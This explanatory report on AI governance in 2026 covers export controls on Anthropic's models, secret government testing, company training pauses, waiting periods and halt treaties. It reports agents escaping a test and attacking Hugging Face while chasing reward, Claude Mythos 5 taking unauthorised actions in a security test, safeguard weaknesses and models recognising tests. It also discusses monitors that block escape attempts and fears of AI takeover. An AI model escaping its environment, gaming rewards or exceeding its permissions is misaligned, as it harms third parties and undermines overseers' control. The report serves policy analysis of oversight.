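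Commerce can impose a new control by publishing a general rule or, more quickly, by privately notifying one company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented, because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

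The order was lawful only if the models were controlled technology and letting somebody use them counted as exporting or releasing that technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the second condition. A user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department itself had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as a release.

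Lutnick's choice of regulation was also odd. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to all foreigners. He did not explain how a foreign intelligence service would use the models.

The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can slowly reconstruct the original code from it.

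*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another argument, that the controlled technology might be the models' answers. Export law covers information needed to develop certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, and a model might supply such information. But this argument would only justify blocking dangerous answers. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which was in dispute.

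Rozenshtein still thought the legal basis plausible at first sight. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but no court seems to have settled the question before the government lifted the controls a week later.

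The government also made the decision quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new misuse classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

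This did change the product, but it may have prevented very little harm. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, it found that older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results. An attacker who could no longer get that help from Fable could get it from one of those models. These tests are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published any that contradict them. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

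Anthropic's promises to the government may matter more in the long run. The company offered officials wider access to important new models and their safeguards before release, along with technical staff and computing power for testing. It also promised to report significant weaknesses quickly. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had helped it develop the approach in the June order.

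### Who lost access

The ban affected people who were using the models for defence. Many allied governments already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The European Union obtained an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the restrictions also applied to foreign AI safety institutes, which reduces the evidence about dangerous models that countries can share.

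The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all from the United States. Anthropic was still arranging access for its foreign partners when Fable went back on sale to the public. Some allied security teams therefore seem to have waited longer for Mythos, which they used for defence, than ordinary customers waited for Fable.

American users also lost both models, although the order did not mention Americans. A narrower ban would have been easy to evade. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that foreigners can hide their location with a VPN and that Americans can forward a model's answers abroad. Anthropic closed these loopholes by shutting out everyone, but this caused much more disruption. Nobody seems to have measured that disruption as economists did for Italy's block of ChatGPT.

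The order also damaged trust. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". R Street expects such fears to push other governments to build their own AI or find other suppliers.

### Why development continued

Lutnick restricted who could use two finished models, Mythos and Fable, but did not restrict the training of new ones. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully keep using both models for research. Foreign employees could not use them for two weeks, which probably slowed some projects. Rozenshtein warned that the ban might exclude researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the weakness.

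Anthropic's competitors carried on as well. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready two weeks after the order, and its customers had a far stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, by September. Chatham House concludes that restricting models just before release does not slow the frontier of development. To slow it, the government would have had to act on training or internal use, for example by imposing a waiting period.

### The security case and its critics

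David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyberweapon usable. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused.

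There is a serious argument for being able to act this fast. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. If they failed completely, criminals could begin attacking hospitals or banks the same day, long before officials could publish a rule and invite comments. Sending a confidential letter also avoids revealing to attackers where to look.

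There is no public evidence that Fable's safeguards had failed completely. Anthropic said that the reported weakness was narrow and that no tester had found a way to broadly unlock Fable's dangerous abilities. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government applied no such controls to the other models that could do the same thing.

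This selectivity led many people to suspect a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court over this when the June letter arrived. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* comments that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

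Officials may have relented quickly because the new classifier removed a real danger, or because Anthropic had agreed to cooperate more closely. Lutnick cited both safeguards and cooperation when he let Mythos return.

The critics have a stronger case on predictability. Within two weeks of its first order, the Garante gave OpenAI a public list of conditions and a deadline. Commerce negotiated with Anthropic privately, in talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily. Other developers could not learn from the case how serious a weakness has to be before the government acts, or what the government would then require.

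### How the voluntary scheme became "de facto licensing"

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may refuse to show its model to the government. The order cites no law that would allow a compulsory permit, and Just Security predicted that the courts would quickly block one imposed without such a law. After 12 June, however, a company that refused had to consider that Commerce could make it withdraw its model a few days after launch.

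*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that this threat made the scheme "voluntary" in name only. It argues that although no single step created a licensing system, the government had come to set the standards for a new model, choose the first users and decide when the public could have it.

Lutnick's words support this view. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI disliked the arrangement too. It called the limited preview a short-term step and did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default".

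The GPT-5.6 launch looked much like licensing, since OpenAI was ready to release the model, waited, and went ahead once officials agreed. But OpenAI would not have broken any known law by launching on 26 June. It had also been giving the government early access to models since 2024, so fear of export controls was probably not its only reason to cooperate. A formal licence would have given OpenAI published criteria to meet and usually a way to appeal, but the company had neither. Transformer calls the result the worst version of licensing.

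### What the government still kept secret

The administration finished the framework at the end of July and went through it with invited companies on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some details from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

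During the 30-day review, a developer would have to keep the model in a secure environment, record who used it and limit employees' access. The framework would be one of the few measures that restrict internal use. The effect may be small, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and by then employees could have been using earlier versions for months.

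Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under freedom of information law in August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework, and another was a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and would reveal confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

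In late 2026 the public still did not know which models the framework covered, which companies took part or who received early access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it, and criminals could learn which abilities officials fear most. It's much harder to justify keeping the steps of the procedure secret. Even the P3CO panel on dangerous viruses, which did not name its members, worked under a published framework.

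Small developers probably suffer most from the secrecy. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies that weren't in the August meetings may not volunteer because they don't know the terms. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) observes that only big companies have read the rules.

### Amodei's proposal for testing on the model of aviation

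Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that he had supported disclosure laws such as California's while the risks were vague. He now considered the risks definite enough for binding rules and based his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, as *Certified Safe* does.

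His scheme would apply to models above a compute threshold. A qualified outside party would test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

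Amodei wants the law to limit the blocking power to these four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under such a law, Lutnick would have needed an outside assessment before acting against Fable, and Anthropic would have known which tests it had to pass. The Center for American Progress wants similar limits on any emergency power over AI models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

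The proposal would apply later in a model's development than the scheme in *Certified Safe*, which requires developers to get permission before a large training run. Under the proposal, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally before any tester had approved it. Amodei accepted in June that stronger measures might soon be necessary, and by late November he also wanted the government to be able to block internal training runs.

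### Fear of political control

Opponents of regulation see the June order as a warning against any power to block releases. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, had argued before the order that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power", however good its designers' intentions. The institute preferred voluntary testing by CAISI, which could see new models a few weeks before release without any new law. Adam Thierer of R Street criticised the order as a step towards central control of advanced computing, but he also blamed Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls.

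The June order also weakens their argument, since the government took two models offline without a licensing law. If Congress passes no such law, officials remain free to stretch export controls again. A narrow law with a right of appeal might restrain them, but only if Congress also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose. Otherwise a president could use whichever power had fewer conditions.

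A testing agency could also be slow. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules can be both ineffective and burdensome. In the same essay, he complains that new medicines typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so even a careful agency could do great damage by falling behind.

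### Doubts about the tests

Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a weakness within days. Reddie argues that no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse, and that a regime requiring perfect safeguards might rule out useful frontier models altogether.

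A regulator would therefore have to decide how much weakness to tolerate, and developers have no agreed scale for measuring it. Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the same report. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a weakness by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The scores would make disagreements clearer, but officials would still have to choose the score at which they withdraw a model.

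The government's benchmark covers only hacking, where a tester can at least check whether an attack worked. Testing for the other dangers is even harder. Anthropic's trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results, and a model may recognise when it is being tested for loss of control. Aircraft inspectors have learned which measurements matter from decades of crash investigations, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models.

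When tests are this uncertain, the rule for unclear results matters a lot. An aircraft stays on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe. Amodei's essay is ambiguous about whether the same rule should apply to AI models. In one passage he would block models that do not meet high safety standards, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In his detailed proposal, the government may step in once an assessment has found an unacceptable risk, so a model with inconclusive results could go on sale.

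## Company pauses from the 2023 open letter to 2026

The US government's June 2026 order kept customers from using two finished models but did not restrict training. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily stopped some training. No leading developer had done so in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking them to.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Other AI development could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, who would use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit.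 If the developers could not arrange the pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have ordered a halt, did not sign.

None of the three companies paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its schedule rather than a pause. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

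Altman's complaint was partly justified. "More powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning, and a developer can't be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. A compute threshold would have been clearer, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The organisers also had not planned a meeting like the one biologists had planned for early 1975, so nobody knew who would decide whether six months had been enough.

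### Why a developer keeps going when it would rather stop

Better drafting probably would not have made the letter succeed, because a developer that stops alone falls behind the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each outcome gives each of them a score from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores here are invented, and A's comes first.

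| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had paused.

Being able to check on each other would let A and B make a conditional promise, to pause for as long as the other does. Say the scores are per month and the pause is meant to last six months. A developer that keeps the promise gets 18. If A secretly carries on from the first day, and B discovers this after *d* months and resumes too, A gets 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards:

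4*d* + (6 − *d*) = 6 + 3*d*

This exceeds 18 only if *d* is more than four, so with these scores B must be able to catch A within four months. A fixed end date leaves a smaller gap. If detection takes a month, A can restart a month early and gain a point before B can respond. A fine worth more than a point would close that gap.

The scores may also be wrong. A developer that is frightened of the technology might give a score of only 2 to racing ahead while its rival pauses. Pausing would then be its best choice if it was confident that its rival had paused, and verification would be enough without a fine. Executives who say they would slow down if everyone did are describing this second game. Outsiders can't easily tell which game a company is in, because it would say much the same thing in both.

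A company may also think it is safer than its rivals. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which fast development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and 60% if somebody else does. In that example, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every developer can believe it is safer than its rivals, and at most one can be right.

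### Two training pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents broke out of a test and attacked the Hugging Face platform. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had reported two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) covers both pauses.

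Neither OpenAI's pause nor Anthropic's was a general halt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes OpenAI as pausing "parts of its frontier-model development". OpenAI still released its Astra model on 3 September. It may have lost two weeks of work on that model's successor, but customers saw no obvious delay. It's less clear what work Anthropic's researchers continued. They could have run small experiments, written code and prepared data for later training without breaking a promise not to train unreleased models.

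The companies did add controls. Nolan reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and stop the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that scans what a model is doing, blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape or exploit its test environment, ends the task and calls a human. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to review the incidents at both companies.

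The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an alarm within half an hour would be a large improvement, provided the monitor detects the attack. Some of the other changes had less to do with the pauses. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before either incident.

None of this removes the cause. Both companies pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to get it by cheating. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents had been pursuing a score rather than a long-term scheme. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had kept treating its environment as a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Engineers can build an alarm in a few weeks, but nobody has shown that they can train this tendency out of a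 model that quickly.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His complaint about pacing applies to both companies, since each decided for itself what to pause, when to pause and when to resume. His complaint about controls is slightly unfair to Anthropic, whose new tool is meant to block an action before the model completes it.

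### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, before either company had disclosed a pause, the statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support work on tools for a slowdown. Its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

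This request is much weaker than the one made in 2023, but it came from people with far more control over the technology. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the first day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August, and it rose further. Amodei, two of his Anthropic co-founders (Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark) and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

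The incidents were reason enough for the companies to pause training, though the statement may have made the pauses easier to announce. Some people in the industry credited the statement with the pauses.

Those who wanted a way to slow development still had to settle when to use it and how it should work. Pachocki wrote, in a post quoted by Axios, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei had been alarmed by how fast AI had advanced since the summer. According to Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, he also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.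 Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing in a reply on the same day as Amodei's essay, quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier*.

By late November the two companies were proposing different restrictions. Amodei wanted a waiting period before a new model could help to build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, preferred a limit, changing over time, on the abilities of superintelligent AI relative to those of humans. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before going further, according to Ifeng's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026). A waiting period is easier to check, since an auditor needs little more than dates and a record of what each model did. OpenAI's version could stop a dangerous model for as long as necessary, but somebody would have to measure the model's abilities and judge the developer's proof.

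Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. As long as that is true, supporters can claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver, and opponents can attack them for plans they don't have. The statement's vagueness probably helped it collect signatures.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced three restrictions, which act at different stages.

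The best-known pause is Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, which, unlike the summer pauses, did not follow an incident. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic would wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

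Those transfers may matter more than the six-week delay. A researcher who moves permanently to alignment adds to safety work every month and stops adding to capabilities, whereas the delay is temporary. In the rough sum for moratoria, most of the lasting fall in risk would have to come from the transfers.

The second restriction is the pause on general release. Amodei said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that this had delayed some launches. Anthropic has not said what test the classifiers must pass or given a date, so outsiders will learn that the standard has been met when the company launches a model.

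The third is the 14-day waiting period for each new model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models would build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Gould and Bostock quote him comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

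Running such a rule takes some care, because a model in training changes all the time and developers save many versions along the way. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sets out a procedure:

1. The developer computes a hash of the saved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and files it with an auditor.
2. The waiting period starts. The developer may test the version for safety and may go on training it, but may not use it for other internal work.
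3. After a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff may use exactly that version.
4. In an emergency the auditor can release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already doing damage.

The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete the waiting period. If developers instead compared each model only with the previous version, they could reach any level of capability in small steps without ever waiting.

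By design, the proposal does not block training. Blocking it as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Algorithmic improvements would also accumulate unused while training was blocked, and could then cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days for the pretraining delay comes from a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. For waiting periods, Lifland gives the model's results for two milestones: full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

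| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six weeks have so little effect because the company's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever researchers have found since November, so the resulting model should be better than one begun in November. The company mainly loses the help that its researchers would have had from the new model in the meantime.

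The research time lost to a waiting period depends on how much worse the previous model is than the new one. If research with the old model runs at 95% of the speed it would reach with the new one, a 14-day wait loses 5% of that time, or about 17 hours. If the new model would have doubled the speed, the same wait loses a week. The losses also compound, because delaying one model delays its successor.

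A waiting period therefore slows companies very little while models improve in small steps and considerably more when each model is a large advance, which is useful in a safety rule. AI Futures Project makes this point about a stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have little reason to oppose such a rule, since they would expect it to hardly slow anyone down.

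The estimates rest on assumptions that favour the measures. For the 60–90-day wait, the group assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures apply only if Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the period of rapid progress, which it has not promised to do. All the figures are medians of very wide distributions.

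They also depend on how much AI is accelerating research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that basis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. If METR's figure is too high, the milestones are further away and the waiting periods would delay them by less.

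Amodei's own standard is the best test of these numbers. Gould and Bostock quote his September essay, in which he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. By Amodei's standard, the waiting period he proposes is too short, and the 14 days Anthropic has adopted are much too short.

Limiting computing power would delay AI progress longer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that the period of explosive progress would come about a year later if, from January 2027, companies could use only 15% of their computation to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in their illustration of a company today. A cap restricts experiments as well as training, so researchers can't simply switch to another stage of development. In an essay quoted by CyberScoop,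 Amodei wrote that he was open to limits on computation but more "enthusiastic" about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for building safer ones.

In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that a cap on compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment has more effect later. They would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

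Measuring a pause only by how long it delays a milestone leaves out one benefit. A new model might sabotage the research it helps with, or try to pass its own goals on to its successor. Testing the model for two weeks before using it in that research gives staff a chance to notice such behaviour, even if the pause barely delays the milestone.

### Publicity and share sales

Both companies were preparing very large share sales when they announced their summer pauses, and a reputation for caution has some value to a company about to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was worried enough to write an essay but not to delay Anthropic's flotation. He doesn't think the industry will reliably restrain itself, because its moral concerns and financial interests do not match.

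The November measures came 11 days after the shares began trading, so they could not have raised the offer price. But they came at a bad time for Anthropic's reputation. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day of the flotation, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. A single day's price movement can have many causes, but investors evidently did not think the company had given up much. They may have agreed with the AI Futures Project that six weeks would make little difference, or thought that better security was worth the wait.

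The case for Anthropic's sincerity is that moving more than 100 people off model-building and postponing a launch are both expensive and hard to fake. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post argues that a sham pause announced this publicly would tempt an employee to expose it. That is a fair argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker if the pause happened to fit the company's schedule, because a whistleblower would have nothing to expose.

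### The missing outside check

The public has only the companies' word for all these pauses. Anthropic has partly addressed this by giving METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", and Altman promised the same in September. Evaluators with that access could presumably see whether a large pretraining run was under way, but none appears to have published confirmation of a pause by early December.

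Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to banking supervisors. Supervisors' findings matter because a government can punish the bank, but METR can't fine Anthropic. Amodei's answer is legislation, so the objection holds until a law passes. His proposals would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block a training run, alongside the aviation-style tests he suggested in June. Amodei also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

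Verification looks technically possible, at least inside a cooperative company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which model and with what data. Staff and AI tools would sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them against the logs. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if the company were trying to cheat.

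Separating safety work from capabilities work is the weak point, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure would be tempted to call it safety work. Dean and Larsen count any job that benefits capabilities as capabilities work, and would publish a random sample of the projects a company had classified as safety work. They also want the figures included in companies' financial disclosures, where false statements carry liability. Now that Anthropic is listed, this would give its promises about pacing some legal weight. Checking a foreign rival that does not cooperate is harder and belongs to the debate over treaties.

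### Rivals catching up

Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Google DeepMind showed no sign of waiting. According to Ifeng, the Financial Times reported the day before Amodei's announcement that DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed Gemini's faster progress partly to recursive self-improvement.

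The best replies concern China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which a short pause would not remove. As AI takes over research, more computing power means more artificial researchers and more experiments at once, so the country with more chips could make up lost time. Parrack concedes that the argument could fail if export controls broke down, or if China pooled its chips and American companies could not. AI Futures Project adds that slowing frontier development in America would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal.

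Neither reply helps Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, which also have plenty of chips. Amodei relies instead on what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good practice gets its rivals to follow. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies soon take an interest in it. Altman's promise on evaluators, made the same day as Amodei's, is a reasonable example of such a race.

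Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which pushes everyone else to go faster. If its standards are still far too low, as he believes, rivals who match them gain little safety and the race speeds up anyway. Whether he is right depends on how many of the practices that slow development spread to rivals. Embedded evaluators slow nobody down, so OpenAI could copy them easily. A waiting period is a better test, and by early December no other leading developer appeared to have adopted one.

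## Proposed bans and treaties to halt frontier training

Anthropic's waiting period slows the whole field only if rivals choose to copy it. Under a treaty, governments would make every developer stop at once and would check that they had. No country has agreed to this, though researchers have written draft treaties and two US lawmakers have proposed a national ban.

### The argument for a halt

Supporters of a halt think compliance rules fail when a mistake can't be corrected and nobody knows how to inspect for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument and provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

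Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it by hand. Training sets billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Testers can find faults, but a clean result may only mean that they looked for the wrong ones. Undetected faults are tolerable in most technologies because an accident shows engineers what to fix. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking, could take control permanently, leaving no chance to correct the fault. Nobody knows how to check that such a system is safe, so a regulator would have no sound basis for approving one.

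Supporters of a halt add that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, far more risk than society accepts from nuclear power. That figure is an opinion, since nobody can measure the risk, and it isn't enough to justify a halt. Suppose a halt would lower the risk only from 10% to 6%, because somebody might cheat or the treaty might collapse. A good licensing system might lower it by three percentage points instead of four, with far fewer drawbacks. Supporters of a halt therefore have to show that licensing would reduce the risk much less than a halt would, which depends largely on whether tests can establish safety.

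A halt also has to last long enough for researchers to learn something. Biologists found out how dangerous recombinant DNA was only after they had resumed their experiments. Under MIRI's plan, researchers could still study existing models. Some developers hope to speed up safety research by having AI do it, but Scher and colleagues would not rely on that, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might have goals of their own.

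### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

A much shorter demand for a halt has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names supporters as different as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

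The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, whereas the new statement sets conditions instead of an end date. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or define the point at which a model in training becomes a superintelligence. Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it only asks for adequate safety measures. In practice it is a conditional moratorium, since developers would still have to stop until the conditions were met.

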